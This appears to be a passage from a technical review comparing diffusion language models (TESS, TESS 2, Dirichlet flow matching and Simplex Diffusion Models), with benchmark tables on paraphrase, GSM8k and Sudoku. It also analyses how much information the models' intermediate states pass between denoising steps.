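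The evidence that averaging beats the original method is much weaker. Averaging has the better SARI, but the original method is 2.5 points ahead on BLEU in simplification and half a point ahead on ROUGE-L in paraphrasing. TESS scores 30.2 in the main paraphrase results but 29.2 in the ablation, for what appears to be the same configuration. That one-point gap is larger than the 0.8-point BLEU difference between averaging and the original method in paraphrasing.

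The ablation also does not show that second choices help. Feedback gives the network a clean copy of its last top word, while the noisy state contains only a badly corrupted copy for most of the run. That difference alone could explain the whole gain. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do not report the comparison needed to separate the two effects, between a version of TESS that receives raw logits and one that receives only projected words.

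They did vary the number of denoising steps. All the scores below are ROUGE-L.

| Steps | Paraphrase | Simplification | Summaries | Questions, TESS | Questions, SSD-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 33.0 |
| 100 | 62.0 | 59.1 | 39.6 | 38.9 | 36.7 |
| 1,000 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 |

On three of the four tasks, TESS does almost as well with 10 steps as with 1,000, even though 10 steps let the network pass a state to the next step only nine times. Those tasks evidently need little computation spread over many steps. Summaries, the longest outputs, do benefit from more steps, but 100 steps are enough for nearly all of the improvement.

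SSD-LM loses 5.5 points when it has only 10 steps per block. Feedback is a plausible reason why TESS does not, because it gives the model a copy of its last prediction without the heavy noise added in the early steps. The comparison can't confirm this, since the two models also differ in that SSD-LM generates text block by block and TESS generates whole passages.

Working on the whole output made TESS much faster than SSD-LM on long texts. With 100 steps, TESS took 74 seconds to generate 5,000 tokens, compared with 4,945 seconds for SSD-LM, which worked in blocks of 25 tokens, and 89 seconds for BART. BART was faster than TESS for outputs under about 1,000 tokens.

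### Turning Mistral into a diffusion model

RoBERTa is small and can handle only 512 tokens. For TESS 2, Tae and colleagues instead started from Mistral-7B, an autoregressive model with seven billion parameters, and continued its training on about 45 billion tokens of public text. This stage, which they call diffusion adaptation, took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 chips.

Unlike a diffusion model, an autoregressive model cannot use later tokens, because a mask in its attention layers hides them. Tae and colleagues removed that mask from Mistral, so every position can use every other one. An autoregressive model also predicts each token one position early. In "The gate is open", it predicts *open* at the position of *is*. Tae and colleagues kept this offset rather than retrain Mistral to predict each token in its own place. Keeping it helped training converge faster, but anyone who inspects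 the model's distributions has to shift them by one position to line them up with the text.

The training examples had three kinds of gaps. In some, the noise covered short spans that made up about 15% of the text, and in others it covered longer spans that made up about half. In the rest, the network was given the beginning of a text and had to complete it, which is how people use the finished model.

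The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. Tae and colleagues compared four existing models and a randomly initialised one after about 2 billion tokens of adaptation. Mistral's output had a perplexity of 24.3, RoBERTa's 20.2, and the randomly initialised model's 54.4. Llama 3, a stronger autoregressive model than Mistral, reached 880 and Llama 2 reached 3,619, so their text was incoherent. Llama 3 still scored 0.93 out of 1 on MAUVE, almost the same as Mistral's 0.95, so MAUVE evidently did not detect the incoherence.

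Tae and colleagues attribute the Llama failures to removing the attention mask, which drastically changes a model's internal activity. They suspect that Mistral adapted better because its developers had already trained it partly with two-way attention, but they cannot confirm this. They note that the Llama models were far from fully trained and might adapt well with more computing power.

After adaptation, TESS 2 was trained to follow instructions on about 326,000 examples. This instruction training could not replace adaptation. A version of Mistral that skipped adaptation and went straight to instruction training as a diffusion model scored close to zero on most benchmarks.

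TESS 2 uses self-conditioning in half of its training examples. Cardei, Ta and Fioretto (2026) found that an even split is not the best choice when adding self-conditioning to masked diffusion models that have already been trained. TESS 2 also started from a trained model, though one that still had to learn diffusion, so a different split might have made its feedback more useful.

### Benchmark results

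The table compares TESS 2 with the same Mistral model after ordinary autoregressive instruction training, and with DiffuLlama, a diffusion model that other researchers adapted from Llama 2. DiffuLlama uses mask symbols and does not pass distributions from one step to the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mistral | TESS 2 | DiffuLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | general instructions, with an AI judge | 77.1 | 63.1 | 0.2 |
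| SQuAD | questions about a given passage | 86.0 | 85.4 | 34.9 |
| TriviaQA | factual knowledge | 50.4 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| IFEval | exact compliance with instructions | 36.8 | 30.5 | 14.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning | 43.3 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| GSM8k | school maths problems | 52.5 | 14.5 | 0.0 |
| GSM8k, after special training | the same | 51.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 |

TESS 2 nearly matches Mistral on questions about facts and passages but is far behind on reasoning. Some of the gap comes from the adaptation data, since Mistral's score on GSM8k fell to 40.7 after ordinary training on the same text. A second version of TESS 2, with a newer Mistral and newer instruction data, raised TESS 2's GSM8k score to 36.5.

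One printed answer illustrates the errors. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. TESS 2 writes that 60 times 3 is 140, then multiplies 540 by 9 and by 3 and concludes that he runs 11,280 metres. The correct answer, 540, appears in the middle of the calculation, although no earlier line produces it. This may be a coincidence, but the model works on all positions together, so it could also have computed the steps in a different order from the one in which they are written.

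None of these scores can be attributed to feedback, because Tae and colleagues did not test TESS 2 without self-conditioning, and DiffuLlama differs in its base model and training data as well as in what it passes between steps. The last row of the table comes closest to comparing the models after thorough training for one task. Both had extra training on an enlarged set of GSM8k-style problems, and their scores differ by 3.5 points, although the DiffuLlama score comes from its own developers. If distributions gave TESS 2 a large advantage in multi-step reasoning, one would expect a bigger difference.

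Tae and colleagues used 100 steps for these tests, but the GSM8k score kept rising when they tried more, up to 1,000. This shows that later steps use what earlier ones pass on, but repeated correction of the top words could explain the improvement as easily as information in the tail. On AlpacaEval, performance fell sharply after 500 steps because the answers became repetitive. SSD-LM's greedy projection, which TESS 2 also uses, had the same weakness.

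### Reward guidance

Tae and colleagues extended SSD-LM's classifier guidance so that a reward model could steer TESS 2. A reward model is a network that learns to score answers from pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. At each step, the gradient of the reward model's score is added to the logits in place of the classifier's gradient, and the procedure is otherwise the same as in SSD-LM. The reward model takes in the unfinished text as expected embeddings from its own embedding table, and a guidance weight scales the gradient.

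The effect of a small push depends on what the network receives at the next step. If the reward model adds 0.5 to the logit of *ajar* in the gate example, the word's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.41, but *open* remains the top word, so projection removes the push. If TESS 2 feeds back the adjusted raw logits, the next step's input includes the push, and several such pushes could add up before any visible word changes. An observer who saw only the top words would notice the guidance late and could not tell when it began.

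Guidance with a weight of 0.25 raised the AlpacaEval score by about 3 points. At much higher weights, the answers degenerated into mostly dashes, which the reward model still scored highly, so its scores were a poor measure of quality when guidance was strong enough. The reward model was also trained only on finished text, and Tae and colleagues do not report how accurately it scores the blended embeddings of an unfinished answer.

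### Watching the text take shape

The code release for *TESS 2* includes a demo that shows the most confident tokens at intermediate steps, "providing a rough idea of the diffusion process". The demo leaves out the less likely tokens, which matter if the network receives its own raw logits as input.

Tae and colleagues also plotted the probability of the top word at each position over a run whose text began "When I talk about music, I". The text had mostly settled about 60% of the way through the run, and later parts of the sentence sometimes settled before earlier ones.

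The noisy state at that point still looks like nonsense, as in SSD-LM. Its signal share is about 0.65. For Mistral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the formula of Sahoo and colleagues then gives the chosen word as the top entry in the noisy list at only about 9% of positions. The network still keeps its text stable, using the fed-back prediction, the surrounding context and the weak evidence further down the list.

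Neither paper tests how much people learn from such a display. A test could show some viewers only the top words at an intermediate step and others the full distributions, then compare how well the two groups predict the final answer or which errors the model will correct.

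## Noise defined on the simplex: Dirichlet flow matching and related methods

In Dirichlet flow matching, the noise is a randomly drawn probability distribution, so every intermediate state is a point on the simplex, and each denoising step moves that point a short way rather than building a new one. SSD-LM and TESS instead add Gaussian noise to logits, and they reduce the network's prediction to chosen words before each new addition of noise. Stark, Jing and colleagues (2024) developed Dirichlet flow matching for sequences with a four-letter alphabet in *Dirichlet Flow Matching with Applications to DNA Sequence Design*.

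### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over probability distributions. A single draw from it is a whole list, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has one positive parameter αᵢ for each of the K words, and its density at the list x is proportional to

x₁^(α₁−1) · x₂^(α₂−1) · … · x_K^(α_K−1)

To draw a sample, a computer generates a positive random number for each word from a gamma distribution with parameter αᵢ, then divides each number by the total.

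For the three words *open*, *ajar* and *shut*, the simplex is a triangle. In Dir(1, 1, 1) every exponent is zero, so all points of the triangle are equally likely. The average of each entry is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, so Dir(4, 1, 1) gives *open* the largest average, 0.67, and the other two words 0.17 each. The entry for *open* has a standard deviation of 0.18. Dir(40, 10, 10) has the same averages, but the standard deviation for *open* falls to 0.06. Parameters well below 1 push draws towards the corners.

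### A path from noise to a word

For a clean word i, Stark and colleagues draw the noisy state from

Dir(1 + h · eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the corner of the simplex for that word, a list with 1 for word i and 0 for every other word. The number h sets the amount of signal. At h = 0 the state is uniform noise, and as h grows the draws gather around the corner. For *open*, h = 3 gives the Dir(4, 1, 1) of the example.

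The density of this distribution is proportional to xᵢ^h, so it depends only on the entry of the correct word. The other words share the remaining probability at random. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the state x can therefore infer

p(word i | x) ∝ xᵢ^h · (probability of word i beforehand)

If the state is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the three words were equally likely beforehand, the correct probabilities depend strongly on h.

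| Signal h | open | ajar | shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

The entries of the state equal the probabilities of the words only at h = 1. Treating them as probabilities overstates the certainty about the word earlier in a run and understates it later.

The training procedure picks a random h, draws a noisy list for every position, and gives the network the whole noisy sequence together with h. The network predicts the clean tokens and learns from the same cross-entropy loss as SSD-LM. With four letters and h = 1, the correct letter has the largest entry only 52% of the time, so to predict well, the network must also weigh the smaller entries against the context. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unification of Discrete, Gaussian, and Simplicial Diffusion* that it is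 enough for an ideal network to know, for each noisy position, how likely each clean word was to produce the observed state. In Dirichlet flow matching, this means knowing the values xᵢ^h.

A simpler path mixes noise and data linearly, as (1 − t) · noise + t · eᵢ, with t running from 0 to 1. Stark and colleagues show why this works badly on a simplex. The correct word's entry is always at least t, and because the entries must sum to 1, only a few can be that large. Once t passes 1/100, at most 99 words remain possible, even in a vocabulary of 50,000. Past t = 1/2, only the top word remains possible, so an ideal network could ignore everything else in the state. The Dirichlet path avoids these abrupt eliminations because every word can produce any point of the simplex at every value of h.

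### How predictions build up in the state

Flow matching generates data by following a velocity, a direction and speed for each point of the simplex. Stark and colleagues first work out the velocity that would be right if the clean word were known to be i:

vᵢ = C(xᵢ, h) · (eᵢ − x)

The arrow points straight at the corner, and the factor C sets the speed so that a cloud of noisy states spreads and shrinks exactly as the Dirichlet path requires. In general C involves the derivative of a function with no simple formula. With three words it reduces to

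C = xᵢ · [−(h + 2 − (h + 1)xᵢ) · ln xᵢ − (1 − xᵢ)] / [(h + 1)(h + 2)(1 − xᵢ)²]

During generation nobody knows the clean word, so the method averages the arrows, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities pᵢ, and takes a short step of length Δ:

new x = x + Δ · (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_K v_K)

The network then makes a new prediction from the new state. Rearranging the formula gives a clearer view of what one step passes to the next. If S is the sum of all the products pᵢCᵢ, then

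new xᵢ = (1 − Δ · S) · xᵢ + Δ · pᵢCᵢ

Each step keeps most of the old distribution and adds a little probability to every word, in proportion to that word's predicted probability times its speed factor. The table shows one deliberately large step, with Δ = 1, from the state (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) at h = 1.

| Prediction for open, ajar, shut | New state |
|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.29, 0.25 |
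| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.46, 0.25, 0.29 |
| 1, 0, 0 (top word only) | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 |

The first two predictions both rank *open* highest, but they give different probabilities to *ajar* and *shut*, and this difference affects the next prediction. SSD-LM's greedy projection would have erased the difference. Replacing the prediction with its top word also changes the path.

These traces fade slowly. Stark and colleagues typically use 100 steps up to h = 8, so each step has length 0.08 and would keep about 98% of the state in this example. With three words, at least about a seventh of the starting distribution remains at the end of such a run, whatever the network predicts. The starting noise and the trained network determine the whole run, because no randomness is added after the first draw.

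Unlikely words also matter independently of the network, because the speed factor C shrinks to zero as a word's entry does. At h = 1, C is 0.26 for an entry of 0.40 but only 0.02 for an entry of 0.01. If the network switches to predicting a word whose entry has fallen to 0.01, the state moves towards that word about twelve times more slowly than it would if the entry were 0.40. A record of only the top words would omit the entries that set these speeds, so nobody could reproduce the run from it.

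Even so, training does not reward the network for hiding messages in the tail, because no training signal flows from one denoising step back to an earlier one, as in TESS. The network learns to treat small entries only as evidence about the clean word.

### Results on DNA

Stark and colleagues tested the method on promoters, stretches of DNA next to a gene where the cell starts copying the gene. Each model generated a 1,024-letter sequence for a desired activity profile, and a separate network predicted the sequence's regulatory activity. The table shows the mean squared error between that prediction and the network's prediction for the real promoter.

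| Method | Error | Network passes |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.0333 | 1,024 |
| Straight-line flow matching | 0.0281 | 100 |
| Dirichlet flow matching | 0.0269 | 100 |
| Dirichlet flow matching, distilled | 0.0278 | 1 |

With only four letters, the straight-line path does nearly as well as the Dirichlet path. Results on the other DNA tests are mixed. These tests use a trained classifier's features to measure how far generated enhancers, another kind of regulatory DNA, differ from real ones. For enhancers from human melanoma cells, the distance was 5.3 with the Dirichlet path and 19.6 with the straight line, but for those from fly brain cells the two paths were about equal, at 15.2 and 15.0.

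The last row of the table is more relevant to the carried state, because it describes a network that has no intermediate states. Since a run of the original model is deterministic, Stark and colleagues could train this second network to go from the starting noise to the finished sequence in one pass. Its error is only 3% higher, so for this task a single pass can replace nearly all of the work the original model does in 100 steps. Training the second network took about six billion sequences, and the result may not hold for text that needs long chains of reasoning.

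Stark and colleagues did not test how much their network relies on the smaller entries. One could replace the state with its top letter at some step and measure how much the finished sequence changes. DNA would suit this test because a person can inspect all four entries at every position.

### From four letters to 50,000 tokens

The original experiments used at most 160 categories, in an artificial problem with a single position. Deschenaux and colleagues rebuilt the method for text in 2026 and found that the existing code could not handle a large vocabulary. To compute C, the code tabulated a function at intervals of 0.001 along each entry and took differences between neighbouring values. With 50,000 tokens, an entry of the starting noise averages 0.00002, a fiftieth of that spacing. The chance that a given entry reaches 0.001 is (1 − 0.001)^49,999, or about 2 in 10²², so almost every entry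 fell between the first two points of the table.

Deschenaux and colleagues made three repairs to the calculation:

- They spaced the table geometrically, with 1,000 points from 0.0000001 to 0.999, so that more than half of them lie below 0.001.
- Where the function comes so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1, they calculated its distance from 1 instead.
- For entries above about 0.01, the formula can multiply a number that rounds to zero by one that overflows to infinity. They replaced it with an equivalent integral in which the two extremes cancel.

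They also changed the training schedule to concentrate on the noise levels where the loss changes fastest. On an artificial problem with 40 categories, the new code roughly matched the published accuracy.

On Sudoku puzzles with 30 of the 81 cells filled in, the repaired method solved 76.7%. Masked diffusion solved 69.4% and diffusion with random tokens 82.1%, both without self-conditioning. This Sudoku test has a vocabulary of only 14 symbols, so it shows that the method works but doesn't show whether it scales. To test that, the models were trained on TinyGSM, a collection of school maths problems with solutions written as short Python programs, where the vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. They were then tested on the GSM8k problems.

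| Dirichlet flow matching on GSM8k | 64 steps | 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Sharpened predictions | 12.1% | 13.3% |

An autoregressive model with the same architecture solved 62.6%. Using eight times as many steps helped Dirichlet flow matching very little, so coarse steps are probably not the main problem. A lack of fresh noise is a more likely cause. In figures quoted by Deschenaux and colleagues, Spherical Flow, which moves word embeddings over the surface of a sphere, solved 6.4% of the same problems when it followed a deterministic path and 32.4% with a sampler that keeps adding noise. Their own Simplex Diffusion Models, which keep Dirichlet noise but replace the velocity with random transitions, also did best when each step discarded the most of the old state.

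In the second row of the table, sharpening the predictions doubles accuracy. Sharpening divides the logits by 0.1 before softmax, which turns odds of 2 to 1 between *open* and *ajar* into 1,024 to 1, so little of the second choice reaches the state. This does not prove that second choices did harm, because sharpening also helped models that pass on only tokens. But on this task, any benefit from soft predictions was smaller than the gain from sharpening.

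With a large vocabulary, the correct word's entry can also be tiny even when it is the largest. In the gamma recipe for drawing from a Dirichlet distribution, the correct word's random number averages 1 + h and every other word's averages 1, but with 50,000 words, the largest of the other words' numbers is typically around 11. So h must reach about 11 before the correct word ranks first about half the time, and its entry is then roughly 0.0002. With DNA's four letters, the correct letter's entry already averages 0.75 at h = 8.

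Nearly all the probability in such a text state is thus in the tail, but this doesn't show how much the tail matters. The evidence for a word is its entry raised to the power h, so at h = 11 an entry half the size of the largest one counts about 2,000 times less. A list of the top words would therefore contain much of what the state reveals about the clean text, even though their probabilities are only a few hundredths of a percent.

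### Other processes on the simplex

Two earlier methods also keep the state on the simplex but add randomness at every step. Richemond and colleagues give each word a positive amount that drifts at random, following a process that, according to *Continuous diffusion language models*, economists first used for interest rates. Dividing the amounts by their total gives a distribution. Floto, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion on the Probability Simplex*, point out that this distribution becomes Dirichlet only in the long run. They add Gaussian noise to logits and apply softmax, with one logit fixed at zero so that the noisy logits can be recovered exactly from the state. Their method differs from SSD-LM in generation, where each of 1,000 small steps starts from the previous state without first reducing it to a word. They tested it only on images of handwritten digits with three shades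 of grey.

Like Dirichlet flow matching, Fisher flow matching and statistical flow matching (both from 2024) follow velocities, so soft predictions can build up in their states too. But they measure distance on the simplex with the Fisher–Rao metric, which magnifies changes in small probabilities. With a two-word vocabulary, raising one word's probability from 0.001 to 0.011 covers about seven times the distance of raising it from 0.50 to 0.51.

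Bayesian flow networks (Graves et al., 2023) use Bayes' rule to update a distribution over words at each position. At every step, the sampler draws one word from the network's prediction, makes a noisy observation of that word, and multiplies the current distribution by the evidence from that observation. As in SSD-LM, the network's second choice of word affects the state only if the sampler draws it, but here the evidence from earlier draws remains.

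Chandra and colleagues connect token, Gaussian and simplex diffusion through a model from population genetics. They replace each letter of a DNA sequence with a population of identical copies that then mutate at random. The state is the proportions of the four letters in that population. A population of one is ordinary diffusion on tokens. An infinite population gives Gaussian diffusion if the copies only mutate, and simplex diffusion if they also reproduce. Increasing the population size therefore moves the model from passing on a token towards passing on a distribution. One copy has four possible states, or 2 bits, while 100 copies have 176,851 possible sets of proportions, or about 17 bits.

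The same connection helped to repair an older form of simplex diffusion, whose formulas involve an infinite sum that computers evaluate incorrectly when there is little noise. Geneticists had met this problem decades earlier, and Chandra and colleagues adopted their remedy, a bell-curve approximation for low noise. On DNA, this reduced the average loss per letter from 8 to 1.30, compared with 1.39 for guessing all four letters with equal probability. The repaired model also matched target profiles more closely than Dirichlet flow matching. For language, Chandra and colleagues compared only the token and Gaussian versions, because simplex diffusion was hard to scale to a vocabulary of about 30,000.

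## Simplex Diffusion Models: the full distribution or only the top word as input

In September 2026, Deschenaux and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Simplex Diffusion Models (SDMs), a form of simplex diffusion that works with a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. SDMs keep the Dirichlet noise of Dirichlet flow matching but replace its small deterministic moves with random transitions. A setting called churn controls how much of the old state each transition keeps.

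The paper also compares networks that receive the whole distribution at each position with networks that receive only its top word. Using the whole distribution improves accuracy, but the gain is largest at the highest churn, where, by the method's definitions, only one word per position passes from one step to the next.

### Separate settings for signal and scatter

For a clean word i, the noisy state is a random draw from

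Dir(c · (a · eᵢ + (1 − a) · u))

where u is the uniform distribution. The signal share a falls from 1 in clean text to 0 in pure noise and fixes the average state. The concentration c fixes how far the draws scatter around that average. In the gate example with a = 0.6, the average state for *open* is (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). If c is 1,000, nearly every draw lies close to this average. If c is 0.1, nearly every draw puts almost everything on one word, which is *open* about 70% of the time.

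Dirichlet flow matching ties the concentration c to the signal share a. For a vocabulary of N tokens, its parameters 1 + h · eᵢ give c = N + h and a = h / (N + h). With 49,000 tokens, a signal share of one half requires h = 49,000, so c = 98,000, and at that concentration the correct word stands out in every draw. SDMs can reach the same signal share with c = 2.

Two limits relate the method to other kinds of diffusion. Deschenaux and colleagues set c = ε / (1 − a) and vary ε. As ε approaches zero, every draw lands on a corner of the simplex. The corner belongs to the correct word with probability a and otherwise to a word drawn at random, which is how uniform token diffusion corrupts text. As ε approaches infinity, the scatter disappears and the state becomes the fixed mixture a · eᵢ + (1 − a) · u. The correct word then always has the largest entry, so the network has nothing to learn. Near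 that limit, the remaining scatter is Gaussian. Chandra and colleagues link the same families through population size, and also trained single networks that can run token, Gaussian or simplex diffusion.

The useful settings were near the token end. Deschenaux and colleagues set c through ν = 1 / (c + 1), which is the state's variance as a fraction of its maximum. In the schedule behind their main results, ν rises from 0.2 near clean text to 0.5 in pure noise, so c never exceeds 4. A version with ν fixed at 0.1 (c = 9) did far worse than the others.

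Because the 49,000 words share so little total concentration, a few of them hold nearly all the probability. The Dirichlet formula implies that under the main schedule, the eight most likely words hold more than 99% of the probability on average at every noise level. Only about a hundred entries per position are large enough to represent as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Printing the top eight words of an SDM state therefore shows almost the whole distribution, although most of those words may be noise. In Dirichlet flow matching with a large vocabulary, by contrast, nearly all the probability is in the tail.

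Training works as in Dirichlet flow matching, with the same cross-entropy loss and no training signal between denoising steps.

### The reverse step and churn

Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts probabilities for every position, and the sampler draws one word from each prediction. It then builds the new state in three operations:

1. It thins the old state, multiplying each entry by a random number between 0 and 1 and rescaling the result so that it sums to 1.
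2. It draws a fresh distribution that leans towards the sampled word.
3. It mixes the two, as W · (thinned old state) + (1 − W) · (fresh distribution), with a random weight W.

Deschenaux and colleagues derive the distributions of these random numbers in closed form. If the sampled word is correct, the new state follows exactly the Dirichlet distribution used in training at the next noise level. This holds for any churn between 0 and 1, so users can change the churn without retraining.

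At churn 0, under the schedule c = ε / (1 − a), the thinning drops out and the fresh distribution is simply the corner for the sampled word:

new x = W · x + (1 − W) · eᵢ

On average, W equals (1 − a_new) / (1 − a_old). The table shows how two states with different histories change in a step where the sampler draws *open* and the signal share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The entries are averages, in the order *open*, *ajar*, *stuck*, *shut*.

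| Old state | New state, churn 0 | New state, churn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.32, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.08, 0.08, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |

Repeating the churn-0 formula over many steps gives a weighted sum of the starting noise and every word the sampler has drawn at that position, with more weight on recent draws. If the signal share rises evenly, at a = 0.9 the starting noise has an average weight of 10%, the words drawn in the first half of the run together have 10%, and the words drawn since then have 80%.

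The tally counts the words drawn, not the probabilities the network assigns. If the network gives *ajar* a probability of 0.30 and the sampler draws *open*, that step adds nothing to the count for *ajar*. But over a hundred steps with the same prediction, the sampler would draw *ajar* about thirty times, and the tally would resemble the prediction. Deschenaux and colleagues describe the result as a memory of the model's beliefs. The main experiments use slightly different concentration schedules, which mix in some thinning or fresh noise even at churn 0.

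When churn is between the extremes, a word that isn't sampled again usually disappears soon. The thinning formula implies that with a large vocabulary, a word other than the one just sampled nearly always either survives intact or disappears. At churn 0.2, it has about an 80% chance of surviving each step, so a word sampled only once has an 11% chance of lasting ten steps.

### One word per position at churn 1

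At churn 1, the paper defines the new state as a fresh draw from the noise distribution around the newly sampled word. The old state can affect the new one only through the network's prediction, from which that word is sampled. As in SSD-LM with sampling, each step therefore passes only one word per position to the next, or at most 15.6 bits, under noise that is independent of earlier computation.

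This is an inference from the definitions, which Deschenaux and colleagues do not state for their own model. They say that SDMs "can carry uncertainty across denoising steps", which is true when churn is below 1, but every SDM in their main comparison uses churn 1. In their appendix, they do note that a token diffusion sampler with the same structure discards the old state at each step, except for its effect on the prediction.

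They also equate the churn-1 rule with the sampler that Boget and Kalousis (2026) used to generate graphs in *Unrestrained Simplex Denoising for Discrete Data*. Simplax, another 2026 method, also has Dirichlet states, but Deschenaux and colleagues show that its sampler reduces to one that works only on tokens.

As in SSD-LM, noise alone determines which words rank second and third in a churn-1 state. Here these words can hold much of the probability, so a reader could easily mistake them for the model's second and third choices.

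The full distribution can still be useful at churn 1, because it gives the network more information about the one word it has to recover. The evidence for each word is its entry raised to a power, as in Dirichlet flow matching, with c · a in place of h. Under the main schedule, that power equals 1 when the signal share is about 0.475. If all 49,000 words were equally likely beforehand, each entry at that point is exactly the probability that the sampler drew its word. The formulas then give how much information about the drawn word each of three kinds of input contains.

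| Input at a signal share of 0.475 | Chance that the top word or token is correct | Information about the sampled word |
|---|---|---|
| Full SDM distribution | 60% | 14.0 bits |
| Top word of the SDM distribution | 60% | 8.4 bits |
| Token under uniform diffusion | 47.5% | 6.4 bits |

When noise pushes the correct word out of first place, the word usually stays among the next few, and a network that receives the full distribution can use the context to identify it. These figures are upper limits for the network, because the expected embedding merges the distribution's entries into one vector. A token model could also get more bits by running at a higher signal share.

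### Full distribution against top word

The main test used TinyGSM, the collection of maths problems with solutions in Python. Deschenaux and colleagues trained networks of 168 million parameters on its 11.8 million problems, then ran one generated program for each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They trained SDMs with three kinds of input:

- The first kind receives the expected embedding of the full distribution.
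- The second receives only the embedding of the top word. The sampler still works with the full distribution.
- The third receives the top word plus a hidden vector from the network's previous pass, their form of self-conditioning.

The top-word version exists to save computation. With 49,000 tokens, computing expected embeddings adds about 29% to the cost of a pass.

The table gives each combination's best accuracy, in per cent, across all the concentration schedules and step spacings that the paper reports. "Sharpened" again means logits divided by 0.1. The last two rows show the strongest token-based diffusion models. "Predict and renoise" is the token sampler whose structure matches churn 1. It draws a word at every position, then replaces some of them with random words.

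| Model | Ordinary, 64 steps | Ordinary, 512 steps | Sharpened, 64 steps | Sharpened, 512 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn 0, full distribution | 15.0 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| Churn 0, top word | 16.8 | 19.3 | 32.4 | 34.7 |
| Churn 0, top word and hidden vector | 18.1 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| Churn 0.2, full distribution | 23.1 | 35.7 | 33.0 | 43.9 |
| Churn 0.2, top word | 14.7 | 29.3 | 30.9 | 42.7 |
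| Churn 0.2, top word and hidden vector | 17.5 | 32.8 | 36.6 | 46.2 |
| Churn 1, full distribution | 32.7 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| Churn 1, top word | 22.8 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 46.4 |
| Churn 1, top word and hidden vector | 29.9 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| Uniform diffusion, predict and renoise | 23.7 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 45.5 |
| Masked diffusion with hidden vector | 19.9 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

With 1,319 problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 4 points between two models. Each figure also comes from whichever of several settings scored best on the test problems, so all the figures are somewhat too high.

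Churn 1 was best in every configuration. With the schedule and step spacing of the headline results, accuracy on ordinary predictions at 512 steps rose from 12.6% at churn 0 to 45.8% at churn 1. A likely reason is that at churn 0, a wrong word from early in the run keeps its weight in the tally and later steps have to outweigh it, whereas at churn 1 a single better draw replaces it. The network was also trained only on noise around correct words, never on real tallies.

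The full distribution seems to help because the network can read the latest word more reliably through the noise, rather than because it preserves second choices from earlier steps. At churn 1, where the state contains no such history, the full distribution beats the top word by 8 to 10 points on ordinary predictions. At churn 0, where the state contains the most history, it is no better on ordinary predictions and 4 to 6 points worse on sharpened ones. A network trained on actual tallies might make better use of them, but Deschenaux and colleagues did not try that.

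The top-word model at churn 1 is also within 1 point of uniform diffusion with predict and renoise in all four columns. When the network receives only top words and the sampler discards the old state, an SDM seems to differ little from a token model. The top words at each step are then a complete record of the network's input, apart from the step number. For the full-distribution model at churn 1, the sampled words would be a complete record of what earlier computation contributed, but they often differ from the top words of the noisy state.

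With sharpened predictions, the full-distribution model's lead at churn 1 shrinks to between 1 and 3 points, which could be chance. The lead also depends on how the sampler spaces its steps. Adaptive spacing, which concentrates steps where the training loss changes fastest, helps the full-distribution model greatly but not the top-word model. With even spacing, the headline schedule and 64 sharpened steps, the full-distribution model solved 20.5% and the top-word model 38.8%.

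### The hidden vector

The third version of SDM is the most accurate. In addition to words, it feeds the network's last hidden layer, 768 numbers per position, from each pass into the next. With sharpened predictions and about 8,000 steps, it solved 57.0% of the problems, while the autoregressive model solved 62.6% in at most 512 passes.

The network computes its logits from the hidden vector with one linear layer, so the vector is closely related to a distribution over words, but it is not one itself, and none of its 768 numbers corresponds to a token. The 49,000 probabilities of the previous prediction would in principle be enough to recover the vector, but the top few words would not. In this version, someone who reads only the likely words therefore misses part of what the next step receives.

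At churn 1, the vector adds 4 to 7 points to the top-word model. This gain cannot come from replacing a lost tally, because a model at churn 0 has the tally and still does much worse. As in TESS, training chains only two passes and does not reward the network for storing messages in the vector, although generation chains all 8,000 steps. Deschenaux and colleagues did not combine the vector with the full distribution on TinyGSM, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

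### Performance against token-based diffusion

On ordinary predictions at 512 steps, the best SDM leads the best token-based model, uniform diffusion, by 9 points, 45.8% to 36.8%. The paper's main text gives 45.8% for both, but this is evidently an error, since the full results and the main figure's caption give 36.8% for uniform diffusion. On sharpened predictions, the lead is 5 points with the hidden vector and 3 without it. The SDM also did better when it refined the whole program at once than when it wrote blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, as SSD-LM does.

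The ranking is different on Sudoku. Deschenaux and colleagues trained networks of 29 million parameters on 200,000 puzzles and tested them on 5,000 others, with 180 steps per puzzle.

| Model | Without hidden vector | With hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| SDM, full distribution, churn 1 | 88.4% | 99.1% |
| Uniform diffusion, standard sampler | 82.1% | 97.8% |
| Uniform diffusion, predict and renoise | 95.8% | – |
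| Masked diffusion, standard sampler | 69.7% | 99.3% |

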